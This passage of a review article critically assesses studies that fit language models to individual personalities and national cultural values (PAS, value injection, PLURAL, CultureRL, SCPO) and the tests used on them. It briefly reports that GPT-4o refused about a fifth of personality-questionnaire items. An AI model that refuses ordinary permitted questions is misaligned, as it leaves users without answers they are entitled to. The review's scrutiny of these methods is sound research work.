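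PAS did best on both Llama models. On the Big Five, it beat prompting with the known answers by 0.31 points on Llama-3-8B but only 0.09 on Llama-3-70B, and PAS itself got slightly worse on the larger model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that large models are harder to adapt to one individual because their training favours general abilities. But prompting improved steadily from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3-70B to GPT-4o, so it seems more likely that larger models are better at using 120 answers in a prompt. If so, PAS would have little advantage on the much stronger models of 2026.

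Llama-3-8B with PAS and GPT-4o with the known answers in its prompt tied on the Big Five, scoring 0.882 and 0.884. GPT-4o did far better on the Dark Triad. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless say that Llama-3-8B with PAS outperforms GPT-4o. Their analysis leaves out the roughly 20% of questions that GPT-4o refused to answer, so its scores describe only the questions it answered.

The results for PPO and DPO are suspiciously bad. Both scored about 1.5 on the Big Five, close to the 1.6 expected from random answers and worse than always choosing the middle option. The training setup described in the appendix may explain this. For DPO, the preferred answer is the person's own and the rejected answer is its opposite, such as "very accurate" against "very inaccurate". This teaches the model which side the person is on but not how strongly, and it leaves out every statement the person answered neutrally.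 Training ran for 250 steps of 16 examples on at most 120 pairs, so each pair came up at least 33 times, which risks overfitting.

PPO's failure is stranger, because its reward was the negative of the distance between the model's option and the person's, which is almost exactly what the test measures. It still ended up near chance, probably because it had too little training or the wrong settings.

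Simpler training worked much better than PPO and DPO. In a separate comparison on Llama-3-8B, the average Big Five score was 0.98 for full fine-tuning and 0.99 for LoRA. PAS was still ahead at 0.88, though full fine-tuning beat it on neuroticism, scoring 0.88 to PAS's 0.98. The evidence that shifting activations works better than changing the weights for this task therefore comes from a gap of about 0.1 options on one small model, not from the much larger gap to PPO and DPO.

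PAS is also quicker to optimise, taking a fifth of the time DPO does and a sixth of the time PPO does in the published paper. This matters because DPO and PPO need a separate training run for every person. Putting the answers in a prompt takes no optimisation, but the model then has to process all 120 of them each time.

None of the Llama methods worked well on the Dark Triad. With Llama-3-8B, PAS scored 1.85 on narcissism and 1.67 on psychopathy, no better than random guessing would score if people's answers were evenly spread. Developers train these models to be modest and considerate, and a small shift may not be enough to make them agree with narcissistic statements. The Llama models couldn't easily refuse to answer, because Zhu and colleagues started each of their replies with the word "Option".

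### Free text and ordinary questions

Choosing options on a scale tests only a narrow skill, so Zhu and colleagues also had the models write about each statement in the long questionnaire, describing a situation and what the person would do, think and feel. GPT-4o judged which text fitted the person better. PAS on Llama-3-8B won 31% of comparisons against the prompt containing the person's known answers, tied 42% and lost 27%, a very small lead.

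Three human judges saw a larger difference. They preferred PAS 41% of the time and the same kind of prompt 21% of the time. They preferred PAS to PPO by 69% to 11%, compared with only 34% to 23% when GPT-4o was the judge. The judges then filled in the questionnaire and rated texts written to match their own personalities, with nearly identical results. This second test is a good idea because people can tell more reliably than anyone else whether a text sounds like them. But there were only three judges, two of them computer science students, so another group could give quite different results.

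The same three people also compared answers to 300 general questions from Llama-3-70B with and without PAS, which tests whether people want an assistant that resembles them. They preferred the version matched to their own personality 38% of the time and the original 31%. A version matched to the opposite of their answers won 29% of the time and lost 38%. The matched version did better, as one would hope, but the effect is modest. If the percentages are based on 300 comparisons, the matched version won about 114 and lost about 93, a difference that chance could produce.

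Making an assistant resemble its user can also make it less helpful, and the questionnaire score measures only the resemblance. An assistant that shares an anxious person's anxiety may give them worse advice. In the interview example, the useful replies are tailored to an introvert but aren't necessarily what an introvert would write.

PAS did little damage to other abilities. When Zhu and colleagues pushed Llama-3-8B towards extreme conscientiousness, its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 73.47 to 74.15. Pushing it the other way lowered the score to 72.75. These are changes of nine or ten answers out of 1,319, but the direction was the same on all eight reasoning tests, so there may be a small real effect.

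### Typical people and people from different countries

Zhu and colleagues chose the 300 people in the main test by sorting all the respondents into 300 clusters and picking the person closest to the centre of each. This covers a wide range of personalities, but it also selects people whose answers follow a common pattern and who should therefore be easier to predict than a random sample.

Results for other respondents fit this suspicion. On openness, PAS scored 0.72 in the main test with Llama-3-8B. Broken down by country, its scores were:

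| Country | PAS score on openness |
|---|---|
| China | 1.02 |
| Singapore | 1.02 |
| Thailand | 1.06 |
| Malaysia | 1.07 |
| United Kingdom | 1.07 |
| India | 1.09 |
| United States | 1.11 |
| Philippines | 1.17 |
| Canada | 1.28 |

All of these are clearly worse than 0.72. Scores by sex and age were also worse than in the main test. The score on neuroticism was 1.63 for women, about what random answers would get, and 1.15 for men. PAS generally still did better than the two prompting methods in these groups, so the ranking of the methods seems more robust than their scores.

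The country results show no advantage for Western respondents. On openness, the model matched Chinese and Singaporean individuals slightly better than Americans or Canadians. CultureSPA's models, by contrast, were considerably better at matching some countries' majority answers than others. One possible reason for the difference is that a person's own answers give the model far more information than a country's name does, so it relies less on its prior assumptions about the country. Another is that people in China who find and finish an online personality test this long aren't typical of the country, and may resemble Western respondents more than other people in China do.

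Zhu and colleagues give cultural explanations for particular scores. For instance, they suggest that the openness scores in English-speaking countries reflect an emphasis on individual expression. These explanations go well beyond the data, because the scores measure how well a model predicts people's answers, not how open those people are, and the differences between countries are small.

### Training on a profile of values

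The Value Injection Method (VIM) deals with values directly and changes the model's weights. Kang and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, start from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed ten basic values that people in all cultures recognise but rank differently:

- self-direction, stimulation and hedonism;
- achievement and power;
- security, conformity and tradition;
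- benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature).

In Schwartz's theory, some values support each other and others conflict. For example, someone who ranks power highly tends to rank universalism lower. A profile gives a score to each of the ten values and can describe one person or the average of a group, such as a country.

VIM fine-tunes a model towards a given profile by teaching it to argue about controversial issues and answer questions about values as someone with that profile would. For a profile with high security and low self-direction, the model might learn to argue for a curfew and to agree that a safe neighbourhood matters more than freedom to do as one likes. The aim is for the model to also give answers that fit the profile on subjects the training didn't cover.

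The value injection test is more demanding than PAlign's. PAlign predicts a person's answer to one personality item from their answers to closely related items in the same facet, whereas value injection predicts opinions and actions from ten value scores, relying on the theory that values guide both. Kang and colleagues tested opinions with questions from the European Social Survey, which records the same respondents' values and views on public issues. The fine-tuned models predicted these opinions better than models given only a prompt.

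The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Kang and colleagues used ValueNet, a set of 21,374 everyday scenarios, each labelled as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to one value. They drew 500 scenarios, 25 positive and 25 negative for each of the ten values, and compared the fine-tuned Llama with a Llama that wasn't fine-tuned but had a prompt describing the profile at length. Fine-tuning was significantly better for achievement and self-direction. The difference wasn't significant for the other eight values, and the long prompt did best for benevolence, hedonism and tradition.

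Fine-tuning gave clear improvements on two of the ten values, more than chance would give at the reported level ($p < 0.001$). But for most values, describing the profile in a prompt worked about as well. Llama had a lower average error than ChatGPT with the same long prompt, and beat it even with a short one, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at playing someone with different values. ChatGPT's training as a polite assistant may have made it reluctant to act on some of those values.

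ValueNet's labels also limit what the test can measure. They link actions to values in general but don't record what people with known value profiles did, so a model can pass by learning that ambitious people do ambitious things. Real behaviour also depends on money, habit and circumstances, so a model that always acted on its values would not imitate a person well.

### When a faithful answer is a harmful one

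If value training works, a model given a profile that ranks power highly and benevolence low should sometimes say unpleasant things. In their ethics statement, Zhu and colleagues warn that an assistant matched to a highly Machiavellian user might validate manipulative tendencies. They propose automatically weakening the shift when conversations show harmful patterns, but they didn't test this.

Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* that models fine-tuned on value profiles produced harmful answers more often than models without fine-tuning. On conventional safety tests, they were also slightly riskier than models fine-tuned on other kinds of data. The second comparison matters more because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Since the difference was slight, much of the added risk on those tests probably came from fine-tuning itself.

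To find out whether the values themselves contributed, Choi and colleagues compared the strength of individual values with the rate of harmful answers in each category of harm. They found significant correlations, which they relate to psychological research linking people's values to their behaviour. Their explanation is that the models write in line with the values they were given, and that some values make some kinds of harmful text more likely. General damage from fine-tuning wouldn't explain why the risk varies with the value profile.

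The remedy they propose is in-context alignment, which means adding instructions to the prompt without changing the weights. This takes little compute and can target the particular value behind a risk. But it also works against the purpose of the training, because an instruction to disregard a person's desire for power makes the model safer but less like that person. A test of the remedy should therefore measure how faithful the model is to the person's profile as well as how many harmful answers it gives.

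## Testing with a second value framework and local judges: PLURAL and reward-based training

Agarwal and colleagues trained models on PLURAL, their set of preference pairs based on the Integrated Values Survey. To find out whether the models had learned values that go beyond this survey, they tested them with a second value framework and had residents of the target countries judge them.

### From survey answers to dilemmas

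The initial release of PLURAL covers 20 countries. Agarwal and colleagues used psychologist Milton Rokeach's classification of beliefs to pick out the survey questions about what people ought to do. Two of the researchers independently labelled the 59 question groups and agreed on 79.7% of them. They kept the 35 groups that at least one labeller had judged to be about what people ought to do, then added six more on review, so the final 41 include some borderline cases.

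They sampled 100 respondents per country to match the national mix of sex, age and education. Their simulations show that 100 people are enough to reproduce that mix closely, but this doesn't mean that 100 are enough to match the country's opinions as closely. If a country is evenly split on a question, the share giving one answer in a random sample of 100 has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

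For each respondent and question group, a language model receives the person's demographic profile, the questions and the person's answers. It writes five triplets, each consisting of a dilemma that such a person might bring to a chatbot, a short reply that fits the answers and another that conflicts with them. The instructions tell the model to "take sides" and not to sound neutral. A second prompt expands each reply to the usual length of a chatbot's answer while keeping its position. The work is split randomly among GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, and all the text is in English. With 41 question groups and 2,000 respondents, this would produce 410,000 triplets, somewhat fewer than the roughly 500,000 that Agarwal and colleagues report.

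One triplet comes from the answers of an Indian man over 60 who didn't finish primary school. In the prompt, a farmer says his family has grown rice for generations, but because of a drought, the government wants farmers to switch to crops that need less water. He asks whether he should stick with rice. The preferred reply advises him to switch, presenting this as a new way to fulfil his duty to his neighbours and grandchildren. The rejected reply tells him to keep growing rice because it is his heritage, an untested crop is risky, and farmers like him shouldn't bear the whole burden of saving water.

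The language model adds a lot that the survey didn't record. In another triplet, a Brazilian factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred reply tells her not to, mainly because she could lose her job. The respondent had presumably answered that she would never join such a strike, but she may have had a different reason, such as disapproval of strikes in general.

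Agarwal and colleagues read 50 triplets and judged 98% of them faithful to the respondent's answers. They also found some mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

### Whether the triplets still differ by country

To test how much of the survey's information remains after this process, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe) a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time with the original survey answers and 78.0% with the triplets, compared with 20% for guessing. To represent each respondent's triplets, they embedded the replies, subtracted each rejected reply's embedding from that of the preferred reply, and averaged the differences. The subtraction is meant to cancel details that both replies share, such as place names.

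The 78% could partly reflect the language model's own assumptions about what Indians or Brazilians prefer, because the model that wrote the triplets was also given each respondent's country. One could test this by generating triplets for the same people with their survey answers shuffled between countries. If the classifier still did well, it would be relying on those assumptions.

The conversion also largely preserved diversity within countries. Distances between respondents from the same country had nearly the same distribution before and after, with an average mismatch of about 5% of the typical distance.

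### The GLOBE framework as a test

GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness) is a study of culture that built on Hofstede's work. It surveyed more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies and scored each society from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions:

- performance orientation, or how far a society rewards improvement and excellence;
- power distance;
- institutional collectivism, or support for collective action and shared resources;
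- in-group collectivism, or loyalty to one's family or organisation;
- gender egalitarianism;
- uncertainty avoidance;
- assertiveness, including toughness and dominance in social relationships;
- future orientation, or planning, investing and delaying gratification;
- humane orientation, or how far a society rewards fairness, generosity and kindness.

*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned the framework into a test for language models. The test has 900 open-ended dilemmas. For each of the nine dimensions, people wrote ten and GPT-4 wrote the other 90. One is about whether employees in the same role should get equal bonuses or bonuses based on merit. Language models use a rubric to rate each answer from 1 to 7. An answer that favours merit, for example, would get a high rating on performance orientation.

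Agarwal and colleagues average a model's ratings on each dimension $d$ to get $\hat\mu_d$, and compare this with the country's GLOBE score $\mu^*_d$. The result is the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\left|\hat\mu_d - \mu^*_d\right|$$

An error of 1 means that the model is one point away from the country on the average dimension.

The two sets of scores were measured differently, though. The managers filled in a questionnaire, whereas another model scored the model's advice. Karinshak and colleagues found that American models averaged 6.83 on gender egalitarianism, while American managers scored 5.06. For Chinese models and managers, the figures were 6.23 and 3.68. Some of this gap may be a real difference in values, but some may arise because the rubric gives near the maximum to any answer that treats men and women alike, which would affect the scores for every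 country.

The judges are another source of doubt. Karinshak and colleagues used a jury of four models and fitted each juror's weight to human ratings. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus got nearly all the weight, leaving almost none for the two Chinese models. On held-out answers, the jury's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.64 points on average. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini alone and found that it agreed very closely with two stronger models. They didn't compare it with human raters, though, and models that agree with each other can share a bias.

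### Error reductions and what they were compared with

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate adapter on Llama-3.1-8B for each of the five countries, with about 18,000 pairs per country. The error fell most for India, by 27.7%, and least for Japan, by 15.7%. All five reductions were statistically significant. The paper's abstract describes the 27.7% as a gain over strong baselines, but the comparison is with the untrained model. In a further test on Brazil with two Qwen models, the error fell by only 6.7% and 6.0%.

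Prompting reduced the error much less. Telling the untrained model the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of these changes was significant. Adding the country's nine GLOBE scores to the prompt often didn't help, even though those scores are the answers to the test.

Both prompts were weaker than a culture prompt because they gave the user's origin and allowed the model to use it, but didn't instruct the model to answer as a member of that culture. Wedgwood and colleagues found that mentioning a user's country can change a model's answers a lot without making them more accurate. PLURAL therefore outperformed prompts that only gave information about the user. It is unknown how it would compare with a direct instruction to adopt Indian or Japanese values.

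The other main comparison was with preference data from real people. The best-known multi-country collection, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), contains 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers' ratings of models' replies in conversations on value-laden and controversial subjects. It has representative samples only for Britain and the United States. Agarwal and colleagues count nine Indians, nine Japanese and one Brazilian in it, too few to train on.

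Community Alignment, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced, is larger and multilingual. It also addresses the problem that people can only choose between the replies they see. If every reply says that men and women have an equal right to a job, a rater who disagrees has no way to show it. The same paper reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 models. Community Alignment therefore uses negatively correlated sampling, in which including one reply makes a similar one less likely to appear beside it.

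Training on Community Alignment brought moderate gains for India and none for Brazil, though the dataset supplied 53,988 Indian pairs and 32,648 Brazilian ones, far more than PLURAL. One reason may be that its raters compared ordinary assistant replies, which differ in tone, length and detail as well as values, whereas the two replies in each PLURAL pair are designed to take opposite sides.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the survey answers mattered, by generating pairs for India from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented personas:

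| Training data | Error for India | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| 5,000 PersonaHub pairs | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 PLURAL pairs | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All Indian PLURAL pairs | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The survey-based pairs did much better than PersonaHub data of the same size. The comparison was slightly unfair to PersonaHub, because Agarwal and colleagues picked its personas by searching for the string "india", which also occurs in "Indiana".

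### Most of the gain is probably common to all five countries

The five trained models were very similar. On the nine GLOBE dimensions, the real profiles of two countries differ by 0.494 points on average, while their models differ by only 0.089. The models therefore retain about 18% of the variation between the countries. Agarwal and colleagues say that post-training erases part of each country's distinctiveness.

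This complicates the headline result. Suppose the Japanese model is 0.089 points from the Indian model, a typical distance. The Indian model's own error against India's profile is 0.943, so by the triangle inequality the Japanese model's error against that profile is at most $0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032$. That is 0.272 below the untrained model's error, so the Japanese model would achieve at least three quarters of the Indian model's 0.361 gain without any Indian data.

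Most of what the models learned thus seems to be common to all five countries' data. It could be a general move away from American values, or just a habit of committing to one side of a dilemma. Scoring every country's model against every other country's profile would show how much of the improvement is specific to each country.

SFT on the preferred replies retained 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two, more than DPO did. The data therefore contain more information about differences between countries than DPO extracted. Other researchers have found that SFT on survey answers alone also makes the models for different cultures more alike. However, the measure used here captures only how far apart the models are, so a method could raise it by moving them apart in the wrong directions.

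### What residents thought

As a human check, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each participant read two replies to each of ten dilemmas, without knowing which model had written which, and chose the one more typical of their country's values. The table gives the estimated probability that participants chose the PLURAL model's reply.

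| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment model | 0.62 | 0.52 | – | 0.57 |

PLURAL's clearest success was in India, where its model beat both alternatives. The results for Brazil and the overall lead over Community Alignment were not statistically significant.

The dilemmas came from the 36 on which the automated judge had scored the two models' replies most differently. This is a sensible way to test whether the largest changes go in the right direction, and for Indians and Japanese they evidently did. But these dilemmas are only 4% of the benchmark. The replies differ less on the rest, so the probabilities there would presumably be closer to 0.5.

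The judges may not always have been responding to values. For a question about planning a family reunion, the untrained model suggested a recurring date and the PLURAL model suggested a WhatsApp group, which one participant called "quintessentially Indian". Using WhatsApp to keep in touch is a custom of Indian families rather than a value. The judges were also mostly young men. Of the 68 Indians, 53 were male and 52 were under 30. Asking the judges about typical values rather than their own reduces this problem, though young men may have a different idea of what is typical than other people do.

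Even so, the judges' assessments are better evidence than a survey score, because the judges knew the culture and the replies were practical advice of the kind people ask chatbots for.

### CultureRL: survey norms as a reward

PLURAL trains the model on finished replies, marked as ones to prefer or avoid. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead let the model write its own replies and rewarded those that agreed with a country's norms. They selected 62 WVS questions that GPT-4o judged relevant to values and on which countries' dominant answers differ. They sorted the questions into eight clusters, such as religion, gender roles and work ethics, and turned each country's dominant answer to each question into a statement of a norm. One Turkish norm is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time.

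During training, the program finds the cluster closest to each question. GPT-4o-mini compares the model's reply with the target country's norms in that cluster. The reply earns +1 if it supports at least one norm, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several replies to the same question and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

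$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four replies earn 1, 1, 0 and −1, their mean is 0.25 and their advantages are about 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The model becomes more likely to write replies like the first two and much less likely to write one like the last. An evasive reply, which earns 0, has a negative advantage here, but its advantage would be positive if all the others contradicted a norm.

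Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 500 questions per country from CultureLLM's data, without the answers. They tested it on the WVS, on Hofstede's questionnaire and on CultureLLM's moderation tasks. These are the averages over nine countries:

| Method | WVS similarity | Distance from Hofstede scores (lower is better) | Moderation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.5 | 245.9 | 41.2 |
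| SFT, culture-specific | 75.9 | 163.5 | 42.7 |
| SFT, joint | 79.5 | 135.0 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, culture-specific | 79.5 | 120.0 | 48.3 |
| CultureRL, joint | 82.8 | 117.7 | 48.2 |

The WVS column is the least informative about generalisation, because the norms came from the same survey. The reward-trained models also did better than the SFT models on the Hofstede scores, which come from a separate framework, and the difference was clear for the culture-specific models. The gains in moderation have the same weakness as CultureLLM's, because the reward discourages evasive replies and a model can score higher just by committing to an answer.

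In earlier experiments, culture-specific models tended to outperform joint models when there were fewer than 700 examples per culture. Here, with only 500 per culture, the joint SFT model scored 3.6 points higher than the culture-specific models on the WVS but slightly lower on moderation. This suggests that which approach works better depends at least as much on the kind of test as on the amount of data.

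Zhao and colleagues also compared open-ended replies to 100 questions from PRISM, with GPT-4o as the judge, and CultureRL won more often than SFT for most cultures. One question was whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The Iraqi CultureRL model answered yes and explained that family is very important in Iraqi values, while the SFT model listed considerations. But GPT-4o's prompt included the country's WVS statements, and the reward was also based on the WVS. The comparison therefore shows that CultureRL learned what it was rewarded for, but it is weak evidence that Iraqis would find its reply more typical.

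The reward is noisy. Zhao and colleagues labelled 101 replies by hand against the Chinese norms, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with their labels on 81%. All of these replies came from the untrained model, so the check wouldn't detect it if the model had learned during training to add a sentence about the importance of family in Iraqi culture whatever the question.

### SCPO: learning from disagreement with a global reward model

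The reward model used in RLHF usually reflects the preferences of whoever rated its training data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a model to a single country. The method, SCPO, focuses on preferences that distinguish the country's raters, then reduces the influence of the most extreme of these preferences.

Take a pair in which a rater preferred reply $y_+$ to reply $y_-$. An existing "global" reward model gives them scores $r_+$ and $r_-$. The probability that this model would agree with the rater is

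$$p = \frac{e^{r_+}}{e^{r_+} + e^{r_-}}$$

SCPO discards the pair if $p$ is above a threshold, 0.5 in the basic version, because the global model already agrees. Each remaining pair gets the weight

$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_+ - r_-)/\beta},\, 1\right)$$

where $\beta$, normally about 1, controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows.

A South African rater asked whether rich people control the government, and preferred a reply that called this a complex topic to one that said some wealthy people have significant influence. The global scores were −0.34 and 1.06, so $p$ is about 0.20 and the pair is kept, with a weight of $e^{-1.4} \approx 0.25$. Another South African rater preferred one poem about families to another, with scores of 1.18 and 1.46, which give a weight of 0.76. The poem pair therefore has about three times as much influence on training as the pair about political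 power.

Oh and colleagues justify this by arguing that large disagreements are more likely to be errors or unsuitable preferences. Some are. For example, one of the most extreme replies in PRISM gives the number of slices in a cheesecake and then switches to computer code. But this approach treats a strong, sincere cultural disagreement the same way as a rater's mistake.

They trained reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada on PRISM data. The table shows how often the models agreed with new raters' choices, averaged over the seven countries. "Disputed" choices are those on which the global model and the rater disagree.

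| Training | OpenAssistant, all choices | OpenAssistant, disputed choices | Tülu 3, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6 | 0 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1 | 27.4 | 62.9 |
| Filtering only | 46.9 | 63.0 | 39.1 |
| Weighting only | 61.1 | 18.2 | 63.0 |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 | 61.8 |

With filtering alone, the model performed worse than guessing. It was trained only on examples it had originally misjudged, and apparently learned to reverse its judgements. Weighting recovered most of the lost performance.

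The headline gain of up to 7 points over ordinary fine-tuning is the result for Mexico, where the OpenAssistant model improved from 60.9 to 67.7. The average gain was 0.6 points, or 1.3 after tuning. With Tülu 3, a larger and more recent model, weighting alone gained 0.15 points and the full method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Selecting pairs by disagreement seems to help the OpenAssistant model, which scored 63.7 with it in a separate comparison and 60.3 with an equally large random selection. It also reduces the training data by between about 40% and two thirds, depending on the model and settings.

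The disputed choices are a better test of steerability. The tuned OpenAssistant model matched the country's raters on only 28.7% of them, barely more than after ordinary fine-tuning. The untuned version matched them on 40.6% and was less than a percentage point behind the tuned model on all choices combined, so it is arguably the better model for representing a country. But many disputed choices probably reflect personal taste, and Oh and colleagues caution against treating them as authentic cultural values.

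On GlobalOpinionQA, SCPO raised the average similarity to national survey answers from 83.0 to 89.7. Oh and colleagues tested only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada. They left out South Africa because the dataset doesn't cover it, and New Zealand and Israel because SCPO had done worse there than ordinary fine-tuning. Similarity rose by about nine points for three of the four countries and fell by less than one point for Australia. They report results for the global model and for another method, group preference optimisation, but not for ordinary fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether SCPO beats it on this test. All the experiments evaluated reward models, and none tested whether a chatbot trained with one would express a country's values better.

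### Representing a culture or reproducing its prejudices

Of the nine GLOBE dimensions, gender egalitarianism was among the most resistant to training on PLURAL. Agarwal and colleagues suggest it conflicts with the safety norms developers have already trained into models. To match some countries more closely, a model would have to endorse unequal rights to work. They leave open whether that would be faithful representation or the reproduction of harmful bias. PLURAL doesn't filter such values out. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to jobs, the dataset contains replies that argue for that view.

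There is a reasonable case for this. If developers remove the answers they dislike, the model will reflect what they wish Indians or Zimbabweans believed, and it will mislead anyone who uses it to understand those countries. Developers would also be deciding again which values are acceptable, when cultural training was supposed to correct their narrow outlook.

The case against it is stronger when the model gives advice. A woman in a country where most people favour men for scarce jobs may ask whether to compete with a male colleague for a promotion. She hasn't asked what other people in her country think, and she may be among the many who disagree with the majority. An answer based on the national average would hold her back because of her nationality. PLURAL's format makes this more likely, because its replies adopt a view and try to persuade the user of it instead of reporting that it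 is common.

CultureRL goes further in the same direction by penalising any reply that contradicts a majority norm in the relevant cluster, even one that explains both sides. SCPO instead gives almost no weight to a rater's contrary choice when the global reward model scores an egalitarian reply much higher. This limits the prejudice a model can learn, but it would also suppress a legitimate difference, such as a strong preference for caring for elderly parents at home, if the global model scored opposing replies much higher.

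A model could avoid part of the conflict by describing a country's views accurately when someone asks about them, and giving advice according to the values the user has expressed. None of these three methods trains a model to distinguish between the two requests.

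## Comparisons of surveys, stories, conversations and word associations as training data

PLURAL's five country models were far more alike than the countries they represent. The training method may be part of the reason, but the data may be too, since survey answers are brief and people in every country answer the same questions. Other researchers have tried material closer to everyday life: stories about manners, simulated conversations, and the words people think of when they hear another word.

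Training on ordinary text, such as news or the Bible, doesn't seem to reliably move a model toward a chosen culture. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) attributes this finding to *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024), which used 237 probes based on the World Values Survey to track how fine-tuning shifts a model's values.

### Survey answers, Wikipedia articles and stories about manners

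Adilazuarda and colleagues started from CultureLLM's survey data and moderation tests, added Greek to its nine cultures, and trained a separate adapter for each culture. They then replaced or supplemented the survey answers with two other sources, the Wikipedia article on each culture and NormAd, a dataset of social norms by country. NormAd's entries contain notes on etiquette, a rule of thumb, and a short story with a question about whether someone behaved acceptably. In one British story, Elena texts Tom before visiting him and asks whether he needs her to leave at a certain time.

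They summarise their cross-tests, which ran every adapter on every culture's texts, in a measure of cultural distinctiveness called C-DIST. Let $M_{i,j}$ be the F1 score of culture $i$'s adapter on culture $j$'s tests. C-DIST divides each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score that any adapter achieved there, and averages the results over the $n$ cultures:

$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_k M_{k,i}}$$

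If the Korean adapter scores 30 on the Korean tests and the Spanish adapter has the highest score on them, 40, Korean contributes 30/40, or 0.75, to the average. C-DIST is 1 if every adapter is the best on its own culture.

Each cell in the table gives C-DIST, the average F1 on the moderation tests, and the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, in that order. Developers had already trained all three models to follow instructions. The models without further training had a culture prompt for the moderation tests.

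| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 30.0 / 45.4 | – / 40.4 / – | – / 49.1 / – |
| Survey | 0.76 / 29.6 / 42.8 | 0.81 / 39.2 / 45.3 | 0.92 / 48.1 / 68.3 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 / 35.4 / 26.3 | 0.83 / 36.7 / 8.2 | 0.89 / 44.2 / 58.3 |
| NormAd | 0.85 / 38.4 / 19.6 | 0.79 / 37.1 / 8.1 | 0.91 / 48.3 / 65.6 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 / 31.2 / 49.0 | 0.80 / 37.3 / 47.1 | 0.90 / 46.0 / 68.2 |
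| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 / 40.9 / 50.4 | 0.83 / 40.0 / 55.2 | 0.94 / 47.7 / 67.5 |
| All three | 0.76 / 38.2 / 52.6 | 0.73 / 37.9 / 64.9 | 0.86 / 44.1 / 67.3 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 28.0 instead of 29.6 for Llama's moderation score after survey training.)

With survey answers alone, Llama's Spanish adapter was the best of the ten on eight cultures' tests, including the Arabic, German and Turkish ones, apparently just because it was a better classifier. Adilazuarda and colleagues call this pattern homogenisation, because the survey data had left little that was specific to each culture. Consistent with this, they found that a single adapter trained on all ten cultures' survey answers averaged 34.6 on the moderation tests, against 28.0 for the separate adapters.

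Adding NormAd to the survey data raised C-DIST in all three models, though only by 0.02 in Gemma and Qwen. Adding Wikipedia raised it slightly in Llama and lowered it in the other two, and adding both sources never scored higher than the survey alone. The paper's claim that narratives consistently improve distinctiveness therefore holds only for NormAd.

C-DIST is flawed because it rises both when adapters specialise and when they become more alike. If all ten adapters performed identically, each would tie for best on its own culture and C-DIST would be a perfect 1.

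Llama's published scores for each pair of cultures suggest that much of its improvement was of the second kind. After survey training, an adapter averaged 76% of the best score on its own culture's tests and 72% on other cultures' tests. Adding NormAd raised these figures to 89% and about 81%. The advantage on an adapter's own culture grew from about 4 points to 8, but performance on other cultures' tests also moved closer to the best. The matching adapter came first for Chinese and Spanish before NormAd was added, but only for Spanish afterwards. Qwen's high score of 0.92 with survey data alone may likewise mean that its adapters barely differed.

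On the moderation tests, training on NormAd raised Llama's F1 from 29.6 to 40.9. Invalid answers fell only from 10.8% to 8.9%, so that drop can't explain most of the gain. But the model has to judge someone's behaviour in NormAd's stories, much as it does in the moderation tests, so practice at judging may have helped as much as knowledge of any culture. Training didn't help Gemma or Qwen, whose trained versions all scored below their untrained versions with a culture prompt.

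The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. NormAd added 239 entries for Arabic and 27 for Korean to the survey data, and no run added the same amount of extra survey text instead. The sources also don't always describe the same people. The mismatch between Spain and Latin America in CultureLLM's Wikipedia baseline occurs here too, and for Portuguese, the survey answers come from Brazil while the Wikipedia article is about Portugal.

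### Lost knowledge or lost answers

Adilazuarda and colleagues also conclude that survey training interferes with factual knowledge. On average, it lowered Llama's MMLU score from 45.4 to 42.8, and the base version's from 35.1 to 33.6. The base version's scores ranged from 19.7 with the Turkish adapter to 48.7 with the Bengali one. The adapter trained on American answers scored 23.0, although Llama is an American model.

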